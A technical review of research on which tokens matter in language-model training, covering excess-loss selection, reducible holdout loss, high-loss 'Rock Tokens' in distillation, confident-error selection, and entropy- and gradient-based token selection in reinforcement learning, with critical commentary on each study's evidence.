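A high excess loss is better evidence than a low one. If the reference model predicts "Canberra" well without having memorised the sentence, the token is evidently predictable. But if the reference model was trained only on algebra, it might also give "Canberra" a probability of 0.10, and the excess loss would be zero, just as for the locker number. A low excess loss can mean that the model already predicts the token well, that the token is unpredictable, or that the reference data didn't cover it.

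### What selection gained

The reference model for mathematics had trained on half a billion tokens of synthetic and curated maths. With its help, the selected tokens gave much better results than training on all the tokens, on an average of nine tests:

| Model | Reference model | All tokens | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Same base model, curated maths | 21.6% | 38.1% |
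| Mistral, 7 billion | Same base model, curated maths | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | TinyLlama | 43.5% | 44.4% |

On a broader mixture of 80 billion tokens, selection raised TinyLlama's average on 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

Not all of these large gains come from avoiding noise. The reference model had read curated maths that the ordinary model hadn't, and its scores passed on information about which parts of the web resembled that maths. Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model without curated data, on the same web pages as the model it guided. They then removed tokens on which the reference model had high loss or high entropy. Training on everything scored 21.5% on six maths tests. The best version without curated data scored 24.8%, a gain of 3.3 points, and the version with curated data scored 44.1%, a gain of 22.6. The scoring rule also differed, but most of the improvement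 seems to depend on what was in the reference data.

### The earlier method

The formula comes from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, who used it mainly to choose labelled pictures. They asked which example, if added to the training data, would most improve predictions on a held-out set. Let D be the data so far, H the held-out set, and (x, y) a candidate example with its label. For an ideal Bayesian learner, Bayes's rule gives

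log p(H | D, (x, y)) − log p(H | D) = log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

Training on an example would help the model predict the held-out set as much as training on the held-out set would help it predict the example. We can therefore find out how useful each candidate is without training on it, by taking the current model's loss on the example and subtracting the loss of a model that has also learned from the held-out set.

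That second model would need constant updating, so Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with a small model that they trained once, on the held-out set alone. They called its loss the irreducible holdout loss and the difference between the two models' losses the reducible holdout loss. These shortcuts made the score less accurate. On a dataset of handwritten digits, its rank correlation with their closest approximation to the ideal score was only 0.51.

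The low-compute score still worked well, especially with noisy labels. In one experiment, Mindermann and colleagues gave 10% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 random labels and trained on the top-scoring tenth of each large batch. Accuracy ended at 23% with selection by gradient norm, 28% with selection by loss, and 91% with selection by reducible holdout loss, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Selection by gradient norm or loss had picked far more of the wrongly labelled pictures than random choice would.

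Even without added noise, selection by gradient norm reached only 61%, against 87% for ordinary training. Paul and colleagues had success on the same dataset, perhaps because they kept half the pictures rather than a tenth of each batch and averaged their scores over ten runs. Large gradients may be a tolerable guide when the data are clean and the selection is mild.

A low score is ambiguous here, just as it is in language models. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), which brought the method to language models, notes that noisy examples and outliers both have high loss under both models. An outlier may be learnable and still get a low score because the held-out set contains little like it.

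Mindermann and colleagues' second model learns from a random sample of the same data, so its loss estimates what a model could learn from more of that data. Lin and colleagues kept the subtraction but used a reference model trained on curated maths, so its loss estimates what a model could learn from the kind of text the researcher wants. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applied the idea to choosing past experience for reinforcement learning.

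### Replications and successors

Reducible holdout loss has done less well in general pretraining. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested it on language models, both with and without counting the overhead of choosing batches. Lin and colleagues themselves summarise the paper as finding that batch selection is not computationally efficient.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, tried excess-loss selection while training GPT-2 models from scratch. Their reference models were GPT-2 models already trained normally on the same corpus. The 124-million-parameter model averaged 38.5% over nine tests both with and without selection. The 350-million-parameter model averaged 42.9% with selection and 42.8% without. The smaller model took 17.9 hours to reach a set validation loss with selection and 5.3 hours without. These results fit with the small gain that Lin and colleagues found without curated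 data, though the experiment isn't a direct replication, because it used no curated data and the models started from scratch.

Bal and colleagues' own method needs no reference model. It keeps the tokens with the highest loss or entropy, much like the approach that failed so badly on mislabelled pictures, but it removes only the lowest-scoring 5% to 20% of texts and then the same share of the remaining tokens. So it mostly skips what the model already predicts well, and keeps the noise along with nearly everything else. The smaller model's average rose by less than one point for the same amount of computation. Training to the set loss took 9.9 to 11.7 hours, still about twice as long as ordinary training, because current hardware handles irregular selections inefficiently.

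*ssToken* (2025) says reference-model methods substantially outperform training on all the data in fine-tuning, but argues for a more practical and flexible alternative. Overall, excess loss looks useful when a researcher has a small dataset that represents the goal and a large, mixed corpus to search. There is much less evidence that it works as a general noise filter. Lin and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100 billion tokens.

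### Does better training show what the selected tokens taught?

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, training on the selected tokens worked better than training on all of them, for the models and tests they used. The selected tokens may have taught more mathematics, or the other tokens' gradients may have interfered. Dropping 40% of the loss terms also gives each remaining one 1.67 times its former weight in the average, so the comparison changes both which tokens are used and how much each one counts. Training on a random 60% of tokens would control for the number of tokens, and training on the rejected 40% would show what those could teach.

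The rejected tokens had probably taught the model something. When Lin and colleagues trained only on the selected tokens, loss on the rejected ones rose significantly, so the model got worse at predicting that kind of text. The maths tests didn't measure that ability. Across five checkpoints of a selective run, accuracy rose as loss fell on selected tokens and rose on rejected ones. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that training on the rejected tokens may be harmful. But all three quantities changed as training went on, so the correlation can't show that one caused another.

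The experiment provides even less evidence about any single token, because it compares sets of billions of tokens. "Canberra" could be in the better set without having contributed to any correct answer. A high excess loss shows that the model could get better at predicting "Canberra" in that sentence, but not whether learning to do so would help it with anything else.

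## Do the tokens with the highest loss in distillation do any work?

In ordinary training, part of a token's loss is usually irreducible. In on-policy distillation, a student that matched its teacher's predictions exactly would have zero loss, even where the next token is random. All of the loss is therefore reducible in principle, at least for a student large enough to imitate its teacher. So if high loss ever marks something worth learning, it should do so in distillation.

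Jiang and colleagues tested this most directly. They identified token types, which they named Rock Tokens, that still accounted for much of the loss after training had levelled off, and measured what happened without them.

### Choosing the tokens

The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The student, Qwen3-4B, first trained on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions, then went through on-policy distillation on four of its own answers to each of 10,000 new problems.

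Jiang and colleagues then scored each token type v:

R(v) = mean loss of v × number of occurrences of v

The scores of all types add up to the total loss, so R(v) measures how much of the remaining loss comes from v. For example, a comma that occurs 5,000 times with a mean loss of 0.2 scores 1,000, while "trapezium" scores 40 if it occurs 20 times with a mean loss of 2. A Rock Token can therefore have a fairly low loss at each occurrence if it occurs often.

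Jiang and colleagues then used a filter to reduce the scores of types whose loss came from unusual contexts. An occurrence passed if its loss was high both before and after on-policy training and enough of the type's other high-loss occurrences appeared in similar text. They multiplied R(v) by the share of the type's occurrences that passed.

They settled on 100 types because longer lists varied too much from one sample of answers to another. These types accounted for about 60% of the total divergence, and occurrences that passed the filter made up 18% of the tokens in the median answer. Most of the types were mathematical delimiters (such as dollar signs and braces), line breaks and other formatting, words that open a sentence ("So", "But", "Wait"), or digits, all ten of which were on the list. Equally common types that were not on the list were mostly content words such as "triangle" and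 "equation".

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two models differ in how they structure an argument rather than in its content. That seems right for line breaks and "So", but not for digits in a calculation, which are content.

### Small gradients that add up

They also compared the Rock Tokens with rare types that had high divergence. These are the medians for each group:

| | Rock Tokens | Rare, high-divergence types |
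|---|---|---|
| Length of the type's average logit gradient | 0.016 | 0.54 |
| Cosine with a reference direction | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Divergence at an earlier checkpoint | 0.21 | 2.02 |
| Divergence at a later checkpoint | 0.19 | 0.85 |

The reference direction is the sum of all the types' average gradients, with each type counted once. A typical occurrence of a Rock Token contributes 0.016 × 0.040 = 0.00064 along this direction, and an occurrence of a rare type contributes 0.0135. A Rock Token must therefore be about 21 times as common as a rare type to contribute as much in total. Many Rock Tokens easily exceed that ratio, since each digit occurs thousands of times.

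*Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how students lose entropy during distillation. Most of the drop in entropy came from a huge number of small updates at tokens where the student and teacher nearly agreed, though sharp disagreements also caused some of it.

However, Jiang and colleagues averaged the gradient vectors of all a type's occurrences before measuring the length. Gradients pointing in different directions therefore cancelled, so 0.016 is not the size of a typical gradient. The average of 1,000 unrelated gradients of equal size is about 32 times shorter than each of them, which is close to the 34-fold gap between the two groups. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in gradient size, because the divergences differ tenfold, but cancellation could account for much of it.

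Jiang and colleagues also call the Rock Tokens' gradients well aligned with the overall direction of training, but a cosine of 0.040 is an angle of about 88 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. Some types did have cosines above 0.3. Real training also doesn't follow the reference direction, because that direction counts each token type only once.

The loss persists partly because of how the tokens were chosen. The score used the loss at the end of training, and the filter required high loss both before and after, so a type that the student had learned to predict as the teacher does would probably have been excluded. The fall from 2.02 to 0.85 may be exaggerated because a rare type's average rests on few occurrences. If the group was picked for high values at the earlier checkpoint, some of those values were high by chance and would have fallen anyway.

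Jiang and colleagues suggest that the loss persists because Adam takes steps that are too small for such frequent tokens, but they don't test this. One pass through 10,000 problems at a low learning rate may also have been too little training for the student.

### Forbidding the finished model to write them

In their first intervention, a knockout, Jiang and colleagues blocked one token type at a time from the trained student's output. They tested 200 candidates, the Rock Tokens and the next types in the ranking, on MATH-500 (500 competition maths problems) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). The student normally scored about 75% on each.

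A token type counted as a "pillar" if forbidding it lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point and the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level. Seven of the 200 types (3.5%) qualified on MATH-500 and three (1.5%) on IFEval, and none qualified on both. Forbidding a type never improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

One percentage point on MATH-500 is five problems. With 200 tests at the 5% level, we'd expect about ten false positives on each benchmark. Jiang and colleagues found seven significant results on one and three on the other. They report that none of the ten remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, and they treat the individual tokens only as candidates.

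They argue that the effect is real because all ten changes were for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way by chance, the probability of all ten going the same way would be about 0.002. But this calculation treats the changes as independent, and they weren't, because Jiang and colleagues compared every knockout on a benchmark with the same baseline score. If that baseline happened to be slightly high, all 200 differences would have shifted downwards together.

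The results also appear to conflict with the list of tokens. If the candidates included every digit, one of the knockouts stopped the student from writing "1", and so from writing 10 or 21 in figures. The student should then have failed many maths problems. Yet no digit is among the seven pillars on MATH-500, which include "certain", "strategic" and "Initialize". "Certain" ranks 16th among the candidates, although it is not a delimiter, a sentence opener or a digit. Either the candidates were not the tokens that Jiang and colleagues describe, or the knockout did not work as intended.

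Jiang and colleagues then checked whether any of nine measures predicted a knockout's effect. The measures included frequency, the student's and teacher's entropy, and the loss before and after training. No correlation was larger than 0.07 on MATH-500 or 0.071 on IFEval. They conclude that a token's importance to the model's answers is unrelated to its loss or entropy.

This conclusion is too strong, because all 200 candidates were chosen for their high total loss. A measure can separate important tokens from unimportant ones across the whole vocabulary and still fail to rank tokens within such a narrow group. Noise in the measured effects would also hide a relationship. If only a tenth of the variation in those effects is real, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13, which is too small to detect with 200 tokens.

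Even a perfect knockout would test only a token type's role as an output. The student can often substitute a similar word, so forbidding types one at a time can't show that the whole group is dispensable. Jiang and colleagues also ran no knockouts on types with low loss, so we can't tell whether 3.5% is low or high.

### Leaving them out of training

In the second intervention, on the target role, Jiang and colleagues repeated the on-policy training with the loss set to zero on the Rock Tokens and on the stretches of high divergence around them. As a control, they did the same with random stretches of matching length and token frequency. They measured average accuracy on three maths competitions with 90 problems in total.

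Full training did best, freezing the Rock Tokens did somewhat worse, and freezing random stretches did much worse. So the student learned something useful from the Rock Tokens' gradients, but apparently less than from those of the random stretches. This is the most informative result in the paper because it compares high-loss text with other text in the same role. But it concerns whole stretches, so it can't show what a single token such as "So" or a line break taught.

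Jiang and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. In their conclusion, they call the effect of freezing on performance "negligible", but in their account of the experiment, they write that Rock Tokens provide "essential gradients". In one passage they report a 1.7-fold speed-up from freezing 18% of tokens, and in another a 1.4-fold speed-up from freezing 30%. If training time were proportional to the number of tokens with a loss term, freezing 18% would make training at most 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as fast, and freezing 30% at most 1.43 times. The student still has to write every token, which limits the speed-up further, so a 1.7-fold speed-up must have had some other cause.

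The poor result for random stretches is surprising. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on a random 10% of its tokens, and it scored 70.6% on MATH-500, against 71.2% with all of them. A 0.6-billion-parameter student did better with a random 80% (38.4%) than with all its tokens (30.2%). These results suggest that freezing a random 18% or 30% of tokens shouldn't do much harm. Removing whole stretches may be worse than removing scattered tokens, and Zhao and colleagues also used a noisier loss, computed only from the token the student wrote. But the Rock Tokens look harmless to freeze partly because the random control did so badly, and it may not do so badly in other set-ups.

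### Confident errors

Xu and colleagues' TIP paper sorts individual token occurrences, rather than token types, by the training loss, which is the divergence between student and teacher, and by the student's entropy.

| Student's entropy | Divergence | Expected effect of training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Corrects errors, firms up fragile knowledge | 40–52%, with the row below |
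| High | Low | Steadies an underconfident prediction | |
| Low | High | Corrects a confident error | 3–15% |
| Low | Low | Almost none | 40–47% |

Entropy was already a popular guide to token importance in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues prove that it misses tokens where the student is confident but wrong. Entropy depends only on the student's predictions, so any score that shrinks to zero with entropy is close to zero wherever the student is confident, whether or not the teacher agrees.

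In one example, the student had to construct a polynomial and gave the generic variable "k" a probability of 99.8%. The teacher gave "k" 30.3% and "2" 49.9%, because the next useful step was to try a specific number. The student's entropy was only 0.02, so selecting high-entropy tokens would have skipped this one.

They support the scheme with their calculation of ideal token weights. If token t gets weight w in a training step of size η, the expected change in the overall loss is roughly at most

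−η · w · φ + ½ · η² · β · w² · M

Here φ (the dot product with the overall gradient) and M (the average squared length) are as before, and β limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. The first term is the progress from moving in a useful direction, and the second is the cost of overshooting. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = φ / (η · β · M)

Substituting this back gives a reduction of φ²/(2βM), the quantity that governed the best achievable progress in a single step.

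The formula for w shows that a token with a longer gradient should sometimes get less weight. If a token's gradient doubles in length and keeps its direction, φ doubles and M quadruples, so the ideal weight halves. Noise lowers the weight much further. Suppose one token has φ = 0.5 and M = 1. Another has gradients four times as long, but they point in inconsistent directions, so it has φ = 0.4 and M = 16. The second token should get a twentieth of the first one's weight, and it can reduce the loss by at most a twenty-fifth as much.

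Nobody can compute these weights during real training, because they depend on averages over all the data. Xu and colleagues use entropy and divergence as stand-ins, so their experiments test the stand-ins rather than the formula.

### Training on a tenth of the tokens

To isolate confident errors, Xu and colleagues multiplied a measure of divergence by a measure of the student's confidence and trained only on the top 10% of tokens. They also tried the 10% and the 50% with the highest divergence alone. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher:

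| Tokens trained on | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7% | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| 10%, confident errors | 76.1% | 21.5% | 17.1% |
| 10%, highest divergence | 74.3% | 19.2% | 15.3% |
| 50%, highest divergence | 76.3% | 21.5% | 21.1% |

Training on confident errors nearly matched training on all tokens on two of the three tests, and it beat training on the highest-loss tokens. The two AIME competitions have only 30 problems each, so a two-point difference is less than one problem. On a travel-planning benchmark, training on the 20% of tokens with the clearest confident errors beat training on all tokens, scoring 12.6% against 11.7% with one teacher and 13.6% against 12.8% with a larger one. Xu and colleagues suggest that a single confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a plan.

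The two selections also used different directions of KL divergence. The training loss averages over the student's predictions, so it mostly reflects how little probability the teacher gives to the student's most likely token. To find confident errors, Xu and colleagues averaged over the teacher's predictions, which gives a high value when the teacher assigns high probability to a token and the student assigns it almost none. In the "k" example, this divergence is 5.27, while the training loss works out at about 1.2. Some of the advantage of confident errors may therefore come from the direction of the divergence rather than from the low entropy.

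Their results don't include the student's score before distillation or after training on randomly selected tokens. Without these controls, "nearly matches full training" is hard to interpret, because almost any selection of tokens might have matched it as closely.

*1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) includes both controls for two other pairs of models. In the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from a better-trained model of the same size. Its average over four maths competitions was 41.5% before distillation and 47.0% after training on all tokens. In the second, a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher went from 10.2% to 12.3%. Training on selected tokens gave these averages:

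| Tokens trained on | 1.5B student, 10% | 1.5B student, 1% | 1.7B student, 10% | 1.7B student, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.1% | 43.0% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Highest loss | 47.0% | 47.2% | 12.7% | 11.4% |
| TIP score | 47.6% | 45.7% | 13.3% | 13.5% |

The TIP score is high if either entropy or divergence is high. Training the first student on a random 10% of tokens gave about two thirds of the benefit of full training, so nearly matching full training with 10% of tokens is weaker evidence than it looks. The choice of tokens mattered much more at 1%, where the highest-loss tokens gave the first student the whole benefit of full training and random tokens gave little more than a quarter of it. For the second student, the highest-loss 1% was no better than a random 1%.

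So the highest-loss occurrences can do a great deal of work, at least for some pairs of models.

### Large disagreements that don't help

One reason a large divergence might not be useful is that the log ratio, as Zhao and colleagues point out, ignores how likely the token was in the first place. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the log ratio is 2.3. It is also 2.3 if the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, but then neither model would normally write the token, and the student produced it by an unlucky draw.

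They trained their 0.6-billion-parameter student on the 10% of tokens with the largest log ratios, ignoring sign. Tokens that both models gave a probability of 1% or less made up a fifth of the selection but half of its total signal. Replacing them with the tokens that had the next-largest disagreements raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 25.6% to 38.4%. Replacing the same number of selected tokens at random helped less. Even the original selection beat a random 10% of tokens, so the size of the disagreement was informative, but many of the largest disagreements were harmful.

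The student may also be unable to use the correction. In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish corrections within the student's reach, where the teacher prefers a token the student already ranks among its most likely few, from those where the teacher prefers a token to which the student gives little probability. They trained the student on 3% of the tokens and measured how much its divergence from the teacher fell on a fixed set of texts. It fell by 0.021 with random tokens, 0.033 with the highest-divergence tokens, and 0.047 with high-divergence tokens whose correction was within the student's reach. TIP's confident errors include both kinds of disagreement.

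A student that gets closer to its teacher does not necessarily get better at maths. When Zhao and colleagues used Wang, Lu and colleagues' method to select 20% of tokens for their smallest student, the student averaged 2.7% on seven maths benchmarks. It averaged 9.4% with random tokens and 16.3% with tokens selected by the TIP score. The method did far better in *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough*, so the result may depend on the models or implementation details.

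The teacher can also be wrong. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the student adds 16 + 72 + 72 + 36 + 4 and writes 190. At the final digit, the student gives "0" a probability of 91.2%, while the teacher prefers "6". The correct sum is 200, so the student had already made its mistake when it wrote "19", and the teacher's answer, 196, is the total without the last 4. Xu and colleagues present this as a confident arithmetic error that the teacher corrects. The token does have the low entropy and high divergence expected of a confident error, but training on it would teach the student to replace one wrong answer with another.

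### High loss on a type and at an occurrence

Jiang and colleagues found that a student loses fairly little when it isn't trained on most of the remaining loss. Xu and colleagues found that a student can learn nearly as much from a small set of high-divergence tokens as from all of them. These results are compatible, partly because the first concerns token types and the second concerns individual occurrences. A token type can have a high total loss because the student slightly prefers "So" where the teacher slightly prefers "Then" in thousands of places, while a single occurrence can have a high loss because the student is about to make a mistake. An average over all occurrences of "6" would mix formatting differences with arithmetic errors.

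Jiang and colleagues removed a set of tokens to see whether the student needed it, while Xu and colleagues kept only one set to see whether it was enough. When many tokens teach much the same thing, a set can be enough without being necessary. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained on as few as one token per answer. Even a randomly chosen token improved the student in all nine of their teacher–student pairs, and choosing one or two tokens with the most extreme log ratios usually matched or beat full training.

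Liu and colleagues also found that some of their best students diverged more from the teacher after distillation than before, even though distillation is meant to reduce that divergence. A token's share of the divergence therefore can't be taken as its share of the improvement in reasoning.

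## Does training on only the high-entropy or large-gradient tokens show that they matter?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives each comma in a correct answer as much credit as each token that states the key idea. Several groups have tried to find out which tokens matter by training on some and dropping the loss terms of the rest. The best-known result is about high-entropy tokens.

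Entropy here means the entropy of the model's prediction at a position. It is close to zero when the model is nearly certain and about 0.67 when the model is split 60/40 between two tokens.

### Branching points

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to competition maths problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The token types with the highest average entropy were often words that set the direction of the next step, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

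Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", because the solution can branch there. Halfway through a proof, a model might write "thus" and carry on, or "wait" and check its work. The second half of "hypotenuse" has low entropy, because the first half almost completely determines it.

One test of this idea changed the sampling temperature separately at high-entropy positions and everywhere else. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the model's choices more random. Lowering it hurt accuracy more at high-entropy positions than elsewhere. Raising it worked much better at high-entropy positions than at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense.

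This is evidence about the output role, and it is weaker than it looks. Lowering the temperature changes almost nothing at a token the model is 99.99% sure of, however important that token is. Raising the temperature everywhere else also affects four times as many positions, and an error at any of them could make the answer wrong.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. In each batch, they kept the gradients of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and dropped the others. These are the averages over six maths benchmarks:

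| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 54.2% | +37% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | +61% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | +24% |

Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy raised the largest model's AIME 2025 score from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% instead substantially reduced its performance. The researchers conclude that high-entropy tokens produce nearly all of the reasoning gains.

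The gradients make it less surprising that a fifth of the tokens was enough. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens. An entropy of 0.01 means that it gives the likelier one a probability of about 99.87%, and the average gradient norm at the logits is then about 0.004. At a 60/40 split, the norm is 0.68. About half of the tokens therefore had almost no gradient, and dropping them could hardly make a difference.

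That doesn't explain why the larger models did better than with full training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the selection helped the models to explore. Training on the top 20% kept the average entropy higher than training on 10%, 50% or all of the tokens, so the models kept trying different approaches. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, so this also changes the later training data. The dropped tokens may have made the model settle too early on one way of solving problems, even if they also taught it something useful.

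### From entropy to gradient size

Lv and colleagues tried to explain why selecting by entropy works. Let ε be 1 minus the probability of the token the model wrote. For small ε, the gradient norm at the logits lies between ε and about 1.41ε, and the entropy is roughly ε · (1 − log ε + r), where r is the entropy of the remaining options. They prove that

log(gradient norm) / log(entropy) → 1 as ε → 0

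On a log-log plot, the entropy and the norm therefore lie close to a line with a slope of 1, but they aren't proportional. With a single alternative, the entropy is 2.3 times the norm when ε is 0.1 and 5.6 times when ε is 0.001.

The proof also covers only tokens that had a very high probability under the model. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 99% and "5" 1%. The entropy is 0.056 whichever token it writes, but the gradient norm is 0.014 for "4" and 1.40 for "5". Selecting tokens by high entropy therefore misses the occasional unlikely token at a position where the model was confident.

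Lv and colleagues object that we can't use entropy to compare tokens from different answers, because a token's gradient also includes a coefficient, which is mostly the answer's advantage. If one answer out of 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so two tokens with the same entropy can have gradients that differ by a factor of 15. The coefficient can also be zero, because the algorithm ignores some tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them.

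Their method, gradient magnitude-based token selection (GMTS), scores each token by the absolute value of its entropy times its coefficient. This approximates the gradient's size without computing it, although "4" and "5" in the example would still get nearly the same score. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models on the top 20% of tokens and averaged the results over five maths benchmarks:

| Model and algorithm | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Top 20% by GMTS |
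|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, DAPO | 41.1% | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 38.8% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| 7 billion, DAPO | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 49.5% | 46.4% | 49.8% |

GMTS beat entropy-based selection in every comparison, including on code and common-sense questions. Its lead over training on all tokens was small, and every run used the same random seed, so differences of half a point could easily be chance. The lead was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 56.1% with GMTS and 53.7% with all tokens. But Lv and colleagues took the 53.7% baseline from Wang and colleagues, who allowed answers five times as long during training.

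GMTS also changes which answers the model learns from. When one answer in 16 is right, its tokens score 15 times as high as equally uncertain tokens in the wrong answers. The method therefore favours rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones. Some of its lead over entropy-based selection may come from choosing better answers rather than better tokens. We could separate these effects by choosing tokens at random while taking as many from each answer as GMTS does.

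Lv and colleagues' most informative experiment trained a model on the tokens that GMTS would reject. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% before training and 41.1% after training on all tokens with DAPO. Training on only the lowest-scoring 80% of tokens raised it to 34.7%, or 77% of the full improvement. Training on only the top 20% gave 102% of the full improvement. These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be the shares of the improvement that each set of tokens caused. The model could evidently learn much of the same thing from either set.

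### Large gradients as interference

Yang and colleagues studied the same kind of training and concluded that large gradients can hinder it. They tested mainly on logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. They divided the tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers into four groups by probability, from below 0.25 to above 0.75.

Yang and colleagues first took a single SGD step using only the gradients of the least likely group of tokens and measured how the probabilities of all the tokens changed. The pattern of changes closely matched the one from training on all the tokens. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more in probability in this step than when the researchers trained on those tokens alone.

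After a full training step, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens with a probability above 0.75 became more likely, even though training should make the tokens in a rewarded answer more likely. This count doesn't measure how much each token's probability changed, so many of the decreases may have been tiny. Still, it means that other tokens' gradients can largely determine how a token's probability changes.

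Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Advantage reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

α · p + (1 − α)

where p is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, the setting for the puzzles, a token with a probability near zero keeps 70% of its weight, and a token with a probability near 1 keeps nearly all of it. Their other method, Lopti, trains on tokens with a probability of up to 0.5 first and on the rest afterwards. If the first step pushes a likely token the wrong way, its gradient grows and the next step can correct it.

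With a 3-billion-parameter model, reweighting improved the puzzle results by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On maths, either method added only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and combining them didn't help further. When Yang and colleagues reversed Lopti's order on the puzzles, training did worse than the ordinary method and eventually collapsed, so Lopti's benefit doesn't come simply from splitting each update in two.

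In another experiment, leaving out the likely tokens altogether made the puzzle results much worse, so these tokens mattered even though their gradients were small. The experiments don't show that the unlikely tokens were useless, because the remedies kept them in training. A token's gradient can teach the model something about that token and still disturb the model's predictions of many others.

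The conflict with Wang and colleagues is also less direct than it seems. A 60/40 split has high entropy, but the token the model writes there usually has a probability of 0.6, so it falls among Lopti's likely tokens. The "5" has a low probability but appears at a position with low entropy.

### Stale answers and clipping

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) proposes that the two studies disagreed because they reused their data to different extents. In this kind of training, the model usually writes a large batch of answers and then takes several gradient steps on parts of it. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Yang and colleagues took 2 steps per batch, while Wang and colleagues took 16.

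To limit the effect of stale data, the algorithm tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, a token in a rewarded answer is clipped, meaning it stops contributing a gradient, once this ratio exceeds 1.28. A token in a penalised answer is clipped once the ratio falls below 0.8. For example, a rewarded token whose probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013 is clipped because its ratio is 1.3. A rewarded token that started at 0.8 can never be clipped, because its probability can't exceed 1 and its ratio therefore can't exceed 1.25.

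For small random changes to the logits, the paper derives that

variance of the ratio ≈ κ² · (1 − p)²

where κ depends on the size of the changes. The ratio of a token with a probability of 0.1 therefore varies nine times as much, measured by its standard deviation, as that of a token with a probability of 0.9. In real training data, the best-fitting exponent was 1.90 rather than 2, so the approximation is fairly good.

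When the answers are fresh, few tokens reach the clipping limits, and unlikely tokens dominate the update because their gradients are larger. As the answers grow stale, clipping removes many unlikely tokens, and likely ones can dominate instead. Gradient measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model showed this reversal. Most of the clipped tokens had both low probability and low entropy, like the "5" in the earlier example.

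On this account, damping unlikely tokens helped Yang and colleagues because their training had little clipping, which would otherwise have damped those tokens. Wang and colleagues benefited from training on high-entropy tokens because clipping tended not to remove them. The paper tested both approaches with 2 and 16 steps per batch. "Damped" combines Yang and colleagues' two remedies. Countdown is a set of arithmetic puzzles, and HiTab is a set of questions about tables.

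| Task, model size and steps | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Bottom 80% by entropy | Damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion, 2 steps | 38.7% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| Maths, 7 billion, 16 steps | 36.0% | 35.0% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
| Countdown, 3 billion, 2 steps | 73.3% | 70.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% |
| Countdown, 3 billion, 16 steps | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.0% | 57.4% |
| HiTab, 3 billion, 2 steps | 44.3% | 45.0% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
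| HiTab, 3 billion, 16 steps | 44.0% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| HiTab, 7 billion, 2 steps | 68.4% | 64.3% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| HiTab, 7 billion, 16 steps | 65.8% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 66.6% |

Some of these results fit the account. Going from 2 steps to 16 made damping worse relative to ordinary training in three of the four pairs. It also brought the top 20% closer to ordinary training in three of the four.

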